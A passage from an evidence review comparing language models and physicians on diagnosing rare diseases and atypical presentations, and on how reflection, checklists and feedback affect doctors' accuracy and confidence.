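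A different confidence signal can help software that scores every disease on a fixed list. Exomiser, a program that geneticists use, ranked the right gene first in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. Among the tenth of cases with the biggest gap between its first and second choices, it was right in 29.0%. Its top score alone was no help, since the best-scoring tenth of cases were at most 4.3% accurate. *One Score, Two Decisions* explains the difference by splitting each score into two parts:

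score = b + r

Here b depends only on the patient, while r depends on how well the disease fits the patient. A patient with many recorded findings may have high scores for every disease. Subtracting the second-best score from the best cancels b and leaves only the difference in fit.

The canceled part can also help determine whether the right disease is on the list at all. If every disease fits badly, the right one may be missing. The researchers tested this on document searches and on matching medical terms to a dictionary, after deleting some of the correct answers. The gap was never the best warning that an answer was missing, and on the document searches it was the worst of three signals. They also proved that nobody can tell from the scores alone whether switching to the gap will help, so finding out requires cases with known answers.

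### Models that beat physicians

Models look far better in other studies of rare diseases. In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models 152 cases from a Chinese repository of published case reports, covering 66 rare diseases. They removed genetic tests, biopsies and other findings that would have given away the diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the right disease among its five suggestions in 78.9% of cases and ranked it first in 64.5%. The figure for physicians was 26.3%.

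That 26.3% is the score of one nephrologist. The study recruited three, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The cases included metabolic, neurological and autoimmune diseases, many of which a kidney specialist would not normally diagnose. The remaining nephrologist couldn't always think of five possible diagnoses. The score is therefore very weak evidence about physicians in general.

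In a better comparison, models still outperformed specialists in the relevant field. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 40 short cases, each covering a different disease and based on a national registry's description. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the correct first diagnosis in 90% of cases. The 15 senior orthopedic physicians averaged 58.7%, and the 27 intermediate ones averaged 42.2%.

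Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-RD*, found much lower accuracy on ordinary hospital notes. They used software to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients, and four medical students checked the results, which left 145 patients. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked a patient's rare disease first 19.3% of the time and in its top ten 35.2%. The study did not compare the models with physicians, so these patients might have been just as hard for doctors to diagnose.

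| Study | Cases | Best model result | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ao and colleagues | 152 published case reports | 78.9%, top five | 26.3%, one nephrologist |
| Li and colleagues | 40 short written cases | 90%, first diagnosis | 42.2% and 58.7%, first diagnosis |
| *MIMIC-RD* | 145 patients from hospital notes | 35.2%, top ten | Not tested |
| *One Score, Two Decisions* | 939 ultra-rare cases as lists of findings | 22.4%, first diagnosis | Not tested |

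Some of the difference is due to the models. Eiz AlDin and colleagues tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the three that scored 90% on the orthopedic cases were leading commercial models of 2025. The diseases also differ, because the orthopedic cases came from an official Chinese list that includes only diseases with clear diagnostic methods and available treatments. These are likely to be better documented than the typical ultra-rare disease.

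The form of the input alone makes a large difference. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave their model, RaDaR, the same patients' records either in full or as lists of findings. With lists instead of full records, the share of cases with the right disease among its five suggestions fell from 66.9% to 35.1% at one Chinese hospital, from 72.6% to 28.6% at a second and from 84.1% to 55.6% at a third. The researchers traced part of the loss to mistakes in extracting the findings and to details that the standard vocabulary leaves out, such as the course of an illness. *One Score, Two Decisions* and *MIMIC-RD* both used lists, so they probably underestimate what the models they tested could do with full notes.

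The source of a case also affects how much irrelevant material it contains. The patients in *MIMIC-RD* had about 128 findings each, many of them possibly unrelated to their rare disease. A published case report is written by someone who knows the diagnosis and chooses which findings to include. Models depend heavily on the most informative findings. *One Score, Two Decisions* reports that deleting the most informative 30% of each patient's findings reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning from 18.6% to 5.6% on ultra-rare diseases.

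Published cases may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the results of Ao and colleagues. But this can't explain every good result, because RaDaR did well on hospital records that were never published. The small models also failed on cases from Phenopacket Store, even though the published reports behind those cases are probably in their training data. A list of findings might not prompt a model to recall a report it was trained on as prose.

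### Common and rare diseases in the same test

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) gave four Chinese models 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease that inflames cartilage throughout the body. For both diseases, the models proposed diagnoses from the initial information and then gave a final answer after seeing test results.

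The models' first diagnoses were correct in 82% to 89% of COPD cases and 7% to 36% of polychondritis cases. When the models were given test results, their accuracy on polychondritis rose to between 25% and 79%, while their accuracy on COPD changed little. A rare disease therefore looks much harder for a model to diagnose at the start of a case than at the end.

Wang and colleagues found 61 reasoning errors behind the model's 55 wrong final diagnoses of polychondritis. In 21 of them, the model ignored negative evidence, such as a test result that ruled its answer out. A preference for common diseases explained only nine, in which the model noticed signs of the rare disease but still chose a more common one. The study included only one rare disease and one common one, COPD, so it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. Polychondritis affects many organs, while COPD mainly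 affects the lungs.

### Whether models and doctors miss the same cases

These studies compared diagnostic accuracy but not confidence, so they can test only whether models and physicians tend to be wrong on the same cases, which is part of the prediction about where models fail.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), which used unpublished admission records from 158 patients at a Chinese hospital. OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the seven models tested, listing the right disease among its ten suggestions in 70.3% of cases. The researchers rated the admitting doctors' own diagnoses from 1 to 5, and 59.5% were correct or in the right direction. Models did better on cases where the doctors had done better. The ratings of the doctors' diagnoses had a rank correlation of 0.57 with whether the models listed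 the disease, and 0.65 when the position on the list also counted.

All seven models did poorly on the same four diseases, including AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal proteins build up in the organs. These diseases tend to cause vague symptoms in several parts of the body, which makes them hard for doctors too. They also had fewer publications than most of the diseases the models did well on. But acquired hemophilia, which also has few publications, was among the diseases the models did best on, so a disease that is little written about can still be easy if its signs are distinctive.

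The correlation probably exaggerates how similar the doctors and models are, because the doctors wrote the records that the models read. A doctor who suspects amyloidosis asks about its symptoms and writes them down, which gives the model better evidence. The researchers removed the doctors' diagnoses from the records, but what the doctors suspected still influenced what the records contained. They found fewer diagnostic keywords in the records of the four difficult diseases. A fairer test would give doctors and models information that neither had collected.

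The orthopedic study meets that condition, and its results suggest some overlap. In 16 of the 40 cases, most of the intermediate physicians were right, and so was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its four errors were all among the 24 cases that most of these physicians missed. With so few errors, this would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Claude got the other 20 of those 24 cases right, so the physicians' errors were a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

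Models can also find a diagnosis that doctors are still missing. Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients with rare diseases, one visit at a time. Its list of up to ten diseases included the right one before doctors first recorded suspecting it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and never in 13%. Doctors had been slow to diagnose all of these patients, so the study was well suited to finding cases where the model did better. Because every patient had a rare disease, the study also can't show how often RaDaR would suggest one to someone who doesn't have one.

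The same selection affects the study described in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), since every patient in it had already gone years without an explanation. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The cases were complex, but not necessarily rare.

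If doctors and models often miss different cases, each could catch some of the other's errors. In a randomized trial by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, physicians who had both RaDaR and internet search were 21 points more accurate on rare diseases than those with search alone. In the orthopedic study, physicians diagnosed the same cases again after seeing Claude's suggestions, correcting 435 of their 872 wrong diagnoses and keeping all 808 correct ones.

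The benefit depends on the model being right. When 28 physicians in the hematology study saw suggestions that did not include the correct disease, their diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse, partly because a list without the right answer gives a doctor little to improve on. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, so a written explanation may not be enough for a doctor to notice that a model has missed a rare disease.

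## Language models on atypical presentations

A model can miss a common, well-described disease in a patient whose signs are unusual. Training data includes plenty of text about heart attacks, but most of it presumably mentions chest pain, so a patient with nausea and an aching jaw may look more like someone with a different illness. The suspected cause is pattern matching, in which the model picks the disease that fits most of the findings even when one or two point to another. Missing knowledge, which explains many errors on rare diseases, wouldn't explain this error.

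Psychologists call a similar habit in people the Einstellung effect. A familiar approach to a problem comes to mind and keeps people from noticing a better one. In diagnosis, the mistake is to count findings without weighing them. For two diseases A and B, each finding changes the odds as follows:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (how often the finding occurs in A) / (how often it occurs in B)

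A finding that is equally common in two diseases does not change the relative odds of each. Ten such findings can therefore matter less than a single finding that is more common in one disease than the other, even though the ten make up most of the case.

### Changing one finding

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when one decisive finding changes. They started with DDXPlus, a large collection of synthetic patients covering 49 diseases, and kept those whose true diagnosis and closest rival differed in probability by less than 0.5%. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person account, called the control case. It then created a trap case by replacing a finding that favored the true diagnosis with one that favored the rival. In the trap case, the rival is the right answer but nearly everything else is the same.

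One control case is a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He and a relative have each had a collapsed lung before, and the expected diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the trap case, his own history is a blood clot in a deep vein instead of a collapsed lung. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the expected diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. The relative's collapsed lung remains as a distraction. The model in this example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

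The main measure covers only the pairs in which a model gets the control case right:

bias trap rate = (pairs where it repeats the control diagnosis on the trap case) / (pairs where it gets the control case right)

GPT-5 got about 2,923 of the 5,383 control cases right and repeated the same diagnosis on about 1,516 of the matching trap cases, a bias trap rate of 51.9%. On the rest of those trap cases, it gave either the correct new diagnosis or a third disease. The last three columns below break down the pairs in which each model got the control case right.

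| Model | Control case right | Repeated the diagnosis (bias trap rate) | Right new diagnosis | Third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29.4% | 27.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B, a medical model | 45.0% | 66.1% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Lingshu 7B, a small medical model | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 41.8% |

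Chen, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read the models' written reasoning and sort their wrong answers into three types, and human experts checked some of the results. In the first type, the model never mentioned the decisive finding. In the example, it would discuss the chest pain and the family history but not the clot. In the second, the model mentioned the finding but didn't work out what it implied. In the third, it explained the finding away, even inventing a medical mechanism to make the clot fit a collapsed lung. These types seem to account for about 35%, 43% and 22% of GPT-5's errors, respectively. The first share is the least certain, because a finding can affect a model's answer without appearing in its explanation.

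### How sound the labels are

Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe the control cases as typical presentations, but they chose patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable. If those probabilities are right, even someone who used the evidence perfectly would get only about half of these cases right. GPT-5's score of 54.3% may therefore reflect the ambiguity of the cases more than its medical knowledge.

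The diagnosis should be clearer in the trap cases. Suppose a past collapsed lung is four times as common in patients with a new collapsed lung as in those with an embolism, and a past clot is four times as common in those with an embolism. Suppose also that the two diagnoses are equally likely in the control case. Removing the past collapsed lung makes an embolism four times as likely as a collapsed lung, and adding the past clot makes it 16 times as likely, or 94% if these are the only two possibilities. The ratios are invented, but any swap of this kind moves the odds toward the new diagnosis. So the models had good reason to change their answers, although a past clot doesn't rule out a collapsed lung and a doctor would want a scan in either case.

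Near-ties may also inflate the bias trap rate. A model that slightly favors diagnosing a collapsed lung gets this control case right for that reason, but the same tendency then counts against it on the trap case. A model with the opposite tendency gets the control case wrong, so the calculation excludes the pair.

Four physicians checked the labels on 1,500 pairs and approved about 96%. For every pair, at least two of three AI judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) also had to agree that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. GPT-5, Gemini or both must therefore have endorsed each new diagnosis, yet both models seldom gave it when they had to diagnose the case themselves. They may be able to follow the evidence once someone names the disease, or they may tend to approve whatever diagnosis they are shown.

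### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that stronger models fall into the trap more often because they have learned the usual patterns too well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the control cases, and both had above-average bias trap rates. But a weak model can avoid the trap by giving another wrong diagnosis. Lingshu 7B had the lowest bias trap rate of the 15 standalone models, but it found the right new diagnosis less often than GPT-5.

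Across those 15 models, accuracy on the control cases correlates with both the bias trap rate (about 0.49) and the share of trap cases diagnosed correctly (about 0.42), though neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models. Models that did better on the control cases tended to name a third disease less often on the trap cases, so they gave both the control diagnosis and the correct diagnosis more often.

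Comparing models by size doesn't support the claim either. In the Qwen3 family, the bias trap rate was 54.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model and about 43% for the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between size and robustness. Their results show that strong models often fall into these traps, but not that their strength is the cause.

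### Unusual signs in real patients

The young man in the trap case has sudden chest pain, breathlessness, low oxygen and a past clot. These are close to the textbook signs of an embolism, so his presentation isn't really atypical. The case is hard because it resembles a collapsed lung. Testing models on atypical presentations requires patients who lack the textbook signs.

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, on 25 atypical cases of common diseases from a Japanese medical journal. All came from real patients whose doctors had first misdiagnosed them. Two physicians sorted the cases into four categories, from nearly typical to markedly atypical. ChatGPT ranked the correct disease first in 3 cases (12%) and in its top five in 11 (44%).

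The paper has a few errors in its numbers. It gives the 12% as 3 out of 12, and it gives the share of nearly typical cases in which the right disease was ranked first as 7% in one place and 17% in another. The list of individual cases supports 17%, or one case in six. That list also shows the right disease in the top five for five of those six cases, but the summary table gives four.

With the corrected counts, ChatGPT listed the right disease in 9 of the 15 less atypical cases and 2 of the 10 more atypical ones. Shikino and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.048), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.10. The drop is plausible, but it rests on very few cases, and the two groups differ in their diseases as well as their presentations. The model is also more than two years old.

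A larger test with real patients is harder to interpret. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models measurements from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care and asked whether each patient had a particular disease. One task used pairs of patients with the same disease but very different measurements. No model recognized the disease in more than 53% of these patients, and Yu and colleagues concluded that models miss atypical presentations.

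However, nine of the 13 models did better on these pairs than on the basic task. GPT-4o scored 52% on the pairs and 48% on the basic task. The models also tended to answer that a disease was absent. GPT-4o correctly confirmed diseases 50% of the time and correctly rejected them 85% of the time. Any model with that tendency will do badly when every patient is ill, whether or not the signs are unusual.

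Some of the published figures also conflict. Mistral 7B reportedly recognized the disease in both patients in 28% of the pairs but in only 16% of all the patients, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same pairs. The study is therefore weak evidence that atypical signs in particular caused the errors.

### Questions that mislead doctors too

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave doctors and models the same 100 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote to suggest a familiar answer but contain a detail that makes it wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible. In another, about blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring it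 on the forehead with a cuff that doesn't exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. These are strange questions that few doctors will ever face, and Kim and colleagues wrote them to expose weaknesses in models, so the gap doesn't measure how the two would compare on ordinary patients. On some other clinical reasoning tasks, the earlier o1-preview did better than physicians, according to Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*

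The physicians' mistakes were almost no guide to where DeepSeek-R1 would be wrong. On the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, almost the same as its 52% on the whole set. Over 15 runs of each question, it was right at least 11 times on nine of the 20 and wrong at least 11 times on eight. With only 20 questions the estimate is rough, and the model's accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 32% to 70%. Still, the result is direct evidence against using doctors' errors to decide where to check a model, even on questions that exploit the habit doctors and models supposedly share.

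### Too little change and too much

In the clinical account of misleading pattern recognition, a doctor sees a familiar picture, settles on a diagnosis and gives too little weight to whatever doesn't fit. The repeated diagnoses in *MedEinst* resemble this. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tests of 32 models on blood cancer cases that unfolded in three rounds. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its diagnosis in the last round was still not fully right 66% of the time. Newer models did better overall, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early mistakes.

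Script concordance tests, which medical schools use to assess reasoning under uncertainty, point to a different problem. The person taking the test reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, learns one new fact, and rates how much that fact raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis. As Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests*, the score depends on how closely the ratings agree with those of a panel of experts. In the usual scoring, an answer earns credit in proportion to how many panelists chose it:

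credit = (panelists who chose this answer) / (panelists who chose the most popular answer)

If 10 of 15 experts say a fact changes nothing and 5 say it makes the diagnosis slightly more likely, the first answer earns 1 point and the second earns 0.5.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten models. According to PcMed Project's summary, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and fully qualified physicians.

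The models typically revised their judgments too much. They overused the strongest ratings and treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The reasoning models gave strong ratings especially often. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, likewise found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, came first, so training models to reason can't be the whole explanation.

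The models gave too little weight to a decisive finding in *MedEinst* and too much to irrelevant ones in the script concordance tests, and fixation on a first impression can't explain both patterns. The question formats may explain some of the difference. A script concordance test presents the new fact alone, with a question about its effect, which may suggest that it matters, whereas a trap case includes the decisive fact in a long list without marking it. A general difficulty with weighing evidence would fit both results better than the clinical account does, and it would predict errors on both atypical cases and ordinary cases with distracting details.

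### Confidence when the evidence conflicts

Most of these studies measured errors but not confidence. *MedEinst* and the study by Shikino and colleagues recorded only diagnoses. McCoy and colleagues described their models as overconfident, but they observed strong ratings of how much a new fact matters, which a model can give without being sure of its final diagnosis. Yu and colleagues reported an AUROC of about 0.83 for GPT-4o, but they seem to have measured how well its confidence separates patients who have a disease from those who don't, rather than right answers from wrong ones.

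Kim and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how much its answers agreed over the 15 runs. By this measure even the best models were overconfident, and smaller models were generally worse. How overconfident they were is uncertain, because the researchers used settings that reduce randomness wherever they could and changed only the patient's age, by a few days, between runs. Under those conditions a model will mostly give the same answer each time, which inflates its measured confidence.

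*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) came closest to the right experiment by varying the evidence and asking for a probability each time. Its 45 synthetic cases described older patients whose memory problems came from either an Alzheimer-type disease or depression. Some cases had clear evidence, some had signs of both conditions, and some lacked important information. Nazzal gave each case to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with three different prompts.

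The model was underconfident overall. Of the 108 answers that could be marked right or wrong, 93.5% were right, while its average confidence was about 78%. It was overconfident in only one of the 12 conditions, where moderate evidence of Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs of depression. There it was right 44.4% of the time and 72.8% confident, a gap of 28 points. In the matching cases without the conflicting signs, it was always right and 85% confident. Accuracy fell by 56 points between the two conditions and confidence by 12, so confidence fell 0.22 points for each point of accuracy, close to the 0.16 for the internists in Meyer's experiment.

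That resemblance is based on nine answers from only three cases, and four of those answers were right. Even if the answers were independent, the model's true accuracy in this condition could be anywhere from about 19% to 73%, a range that just includes its stated confidence. This was also the worst result among 12 conditions, and picking out the worst result tends to exaggerate a problem.

The errors were also one-sided. When the evidence moderately favored depression but some signs pointed to Alzheimer's, the model was right every time. It also tended to choose depression when the evidence was balanced. Conflicting evidence may therefore have caused errors only when it pointed to the answer the model already tended to give.

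A more reliable result uses all 135 answers. Missing information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If that holds for other models, low confidence would be better for identifying patients with incomplete records than patients with contradictory signs. Atypical presentations often involve contradictory signs. The stronger model, GPT-5.5, made no errors on these cases, so they can't show whether its confidence would drop when it was wrong.

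Researchers could run a harder test with the *MedEinst* pairs by asking models for a probability with their diagnosis of each case. They could then check whether models are less confident when they repeat the first diagnosis on the trap case than when they correctly change it. Giving doctors the same pairs would show whether their confidence fails on the same cases.

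## What has reduced overconfidence in physicians

Medical researchers have tried to prevent confident misdiagnoses by having doctors reflect on their first answer, use a checklist or find out how their earlier diagnoses turned out. Some of these methods make diagnoses slightly more accurate, but there is much less evidence that they make doctors' confidence more reliable, especially on difficult cases.

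A method can reduce overconfidence by raising accuracy alone. If accuracy rises by 10 points and confidence stays the same, overconfidence falls by 10 points, but doctors may be no better at noticing which of their diagnoses are wrong.

### Deliberate reflection

Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, have done much of the research on a procedure known as deliberate reflection. The usual steps, as Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, set them out, are:

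1. Write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind, then go back to the case.
2. List the findings that support this diagnosis and the findings that contradict it.
3. Name some alternative diagnoses.
4. List the findings for and against each alternative.
5. Rank all the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

The reflection procedure makes doctors look for findings that don't fit their diagnosis, which people tend to neglect once they have an answer. If neglecting these findings causes overconfidence, reflection should reduce it.

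Mamede, Schmidt and their colleagues tested this in dermatology (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019, *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*). They asked 61 final-year medical students in Brazil to diagnose 12 photographs of skin conditions. The students had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. One group then reflected for three and a half minutes, considering two alternatives, while the other worked on a crossword. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating.

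The students who reflected got 49.7% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 38.4% for the crossword group. About half of that difference was already present in their first diagnoses, before anyone reflected (46.0% and 40.5%). Reflection raised accuracy by about 4 points, while the crossword group's accuracy fell by 2.

Reflection had no significant effect on confidence or calibration. Average overconfidence was 15 points in the reflection group and 20 in the crossword group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After reflecting, students' estimates of how many of the 12 they had got right did not correlate with their scores.

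Costa Filho and colleagues then split the photographs into the six that students found easier and the six they found harder:

| Photographs | Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Crossword | 60.1% | 65.9% | +6 points |
| Easier | Reflection | 76.8% | 69.2% | −8 points |
| Harder | Crossword | 16.7% | 51.8% | +35 points |
| Harder | Reflection | 22.7% | 59.3% | +37 points |

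Students who reflected were less overconfident than the crossword group only on the easier photographs, where overconfidence was already low. For each point of accuracy lost between the easier and harder photographs, confidence fell by 0.32 points in the crossword group and 0.18 points in the reflection group. By this measure, the students who reflected adjusted their confidence less to difficulty. The comparison is rough because the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition in turn instead of randomizing individual students. They also used the students' own scores to sort the photographs into easier and harder ones, which exaggerates the hard-easy effect.

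Reflection can help qualified doctors a little on difficult cases. In *Think Twice* (2020), Mamede, Hautz and colleagues gave eight difficult written cases to 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss internal medicine exam. For each case, the physicians gave a quick first diagnosis, saw the case again and gave a final diagnosis. Before the final diagnosis, some listed findings that supported their first answer, some listed findings against it, some did both, and some did neither.

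Average scores rose from 22% to 26% of the available marks. The gains did not differ significantly among the four groups, so rereading the case may account for much of the benefit. The researchers had thought that searching for contradictory findings might help most. They did not measure confidence.

Lambe and colleagues found no benefit from reflecting on alternative diagnoses in a study of 186 Irish medical students. Students who gave only a first impression were right in 47% of cases. Final diagnoses were right in 42% of cases among students who had to reflect on two alternatives, and in 41% among those asked for six, who managed three on average. Reflecting changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong ones. It did not significantly change the students' confidence.

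The students listed the right disease in about 70% of cases but often did not choose it, so many of their errors came from weighing the options badly.

### Letting doctors choose what to review

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (2015), let 47 residents in Canada decide which of their diagnoses to reconsider, as doctors must in a clinic. The residents diagnosed 16 cases quickly, then went through them again and kept or changed each answer. Half the residents could reread the full case, and the other half saw only the patient's main complaint and photograph.

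Residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. Residents who could reread the case changed more answers but did not become more accurate.

Residents had some ability to tell which of their diagnoses were wrong. They revised about 13% of those that were wrong or only partly right, compared with 2% of those that were right, but left most of their errors unchanged. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each case the second time, so the experiment tested a brief second look, not the full reflection procedure. The full procedure can be too slow for ordinary practice. Monteiro and colleagues cite a study in which doctors needed two hours to work through 16 cases, with no overall gain in accuracy.

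### Content and process checklists

A checklist takes some of this choice away from the doctor. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), Ely, Graber and Croskerry pointed to aviation, where pilots adopted checklists after a bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release a lock. They proposed three kinds of checklist for diagnosis.

Their general checklist is a process checklist. It reminds physicians to take their own history of the patient, pause, and ask what the worst case would be. Their differential diagnosis checklists, of which Ely wrote 46, are content checklists that each list possible causes of a complaint such as dizziness or chest pain. The third kind lists common pitfalls in diagnosing a particular disease.

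Ely and colleagues had not formally tested the lists, but they described a case in which one seemed to help. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was short of breath, and a resident had treated her for a flare-up of that disease. The list for breathlessness prompted a further test, which led to a scan that showed blood clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warned that many other uses of the lists had changed nothing or led to tests with negative results.

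Process checklists have done poorly in trials. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one based on the mnemonic SLOW, whose first question is "Sure about that? Why?" *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that it made no difference to diagnostic accuracy on cases designed to induce biased reasoning.

In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* (McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), 14 radiographers read five sets of X-rays with an AI system's help, then reread them with a checklist for searching the images thoroughly. Three got fewer right the second time, and none got more right. Average confidence hardly changed.

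Content checklists have a better but inconsistent record. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites studies by Sibbald in which clinicians made fewer errors on heart tracings and heart valve examinations when they checked their diagnosis against a list. The US health research agency AHRQ notes that the effects are often small or limited to some clinicians. Among the surgical trainees in *Diagnostic Errors*, senior trainees made fewer errors than junior ones, but differential diagnosis checklists made no significant difference.

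### When the right diagnosis is missing from the list

A content checklist can't include every disease. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, measured what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. They gave 90 medical students in Berlin six simulated patients with shortness of breath. The students could order up to 30 tests for each patient before giving a diagnosis and rating their confidence from 10 to 100.

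The control group only had to give a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, a method called a forced differential. The rest did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses to consult. That list contained the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and the researchers warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing.

| Condition | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
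|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 59% | +10 points |
| Forced differential | 53% | 65% | +12 points |
| Checklist with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73% | −2 points |
| Checklist without it | 43% | 68% | +25 points |

Requiring students to list a differential diagnosis did not, on its own, significantly improve their accuracy. The checklist greatly improved accuracy when it included the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than in the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty and whether the answers were correct, students' confidence rose by about 10 points with either version of the checklist, even though only the version with the correct diagnosis improved accuracy.

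The checklists did not improve discrimination either. Kämmer and colleagues measured it by subtracting each student's average confidence when wrong from their average confidence when right. The difference was 11 points in the control group, 17 with the forced differential, 10 with the incomplete checklist and 3 with the complete one. None of the last three differed significantly from the control group, and the estimates are imprecise because each student had only six cases.

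These averages suggest how complete a list has to be. Let q be the share of patients whose disease is on it:

accuracy = 75q + 43(1 − q)

overconfidence = −2q + 25(1 − q)

Students using the checklist would be more accurate than the control group (49%) if q is above about 19%, but less overconfident than the control group (10 points) only if q is above about 55%. Between those values, the checklist would make students both more accurate and more overconfident. The exact thresholds depend on small samples, but the gap between them arises because the checklist makes students more confident on cases it doesn't cover.

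Rare diseases are the most likely to be missing from these lists. Ely and colleagues wanted each list to be short but still cover the causes in at least 99% of patients. That is a sensible aim for a clinic, but a list can meet it and still omit nearly all of the more than 7,000 rare diseases. The lists are more likely to help with an atypical presentation of a common disease, provided the disease is on the list for the patient's actual complaint. A heart attack, for example, has to be on the list for nausea as well as the list for chest pain.

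Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) estimated the average effect of tools like these in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, a meta-analysis of checklists, reflection and similar aids for doctors to use at work. Across 26 studies, the tools improved accuracy by an estimated 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), or about 3 percentage points if doctors' scores vary as much as those of the dermatology students. The effect did not differ significantly between subgroups of studies. The estimate covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether the tools made anyone's confidence more reliable.

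### Feedback on earlier diagnoses

Doctors seldom find out that a diagnosis was wrong, so they may take silence as a sign that they were right. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) tested whether feedback would correct this. They recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five options for each. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

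| Feedback on the first 20 X-rays | Accuracy on the next ten | Confidence | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 0.12 |
| Correct diagnosis, explained | 68% | 64% | 0.19 |

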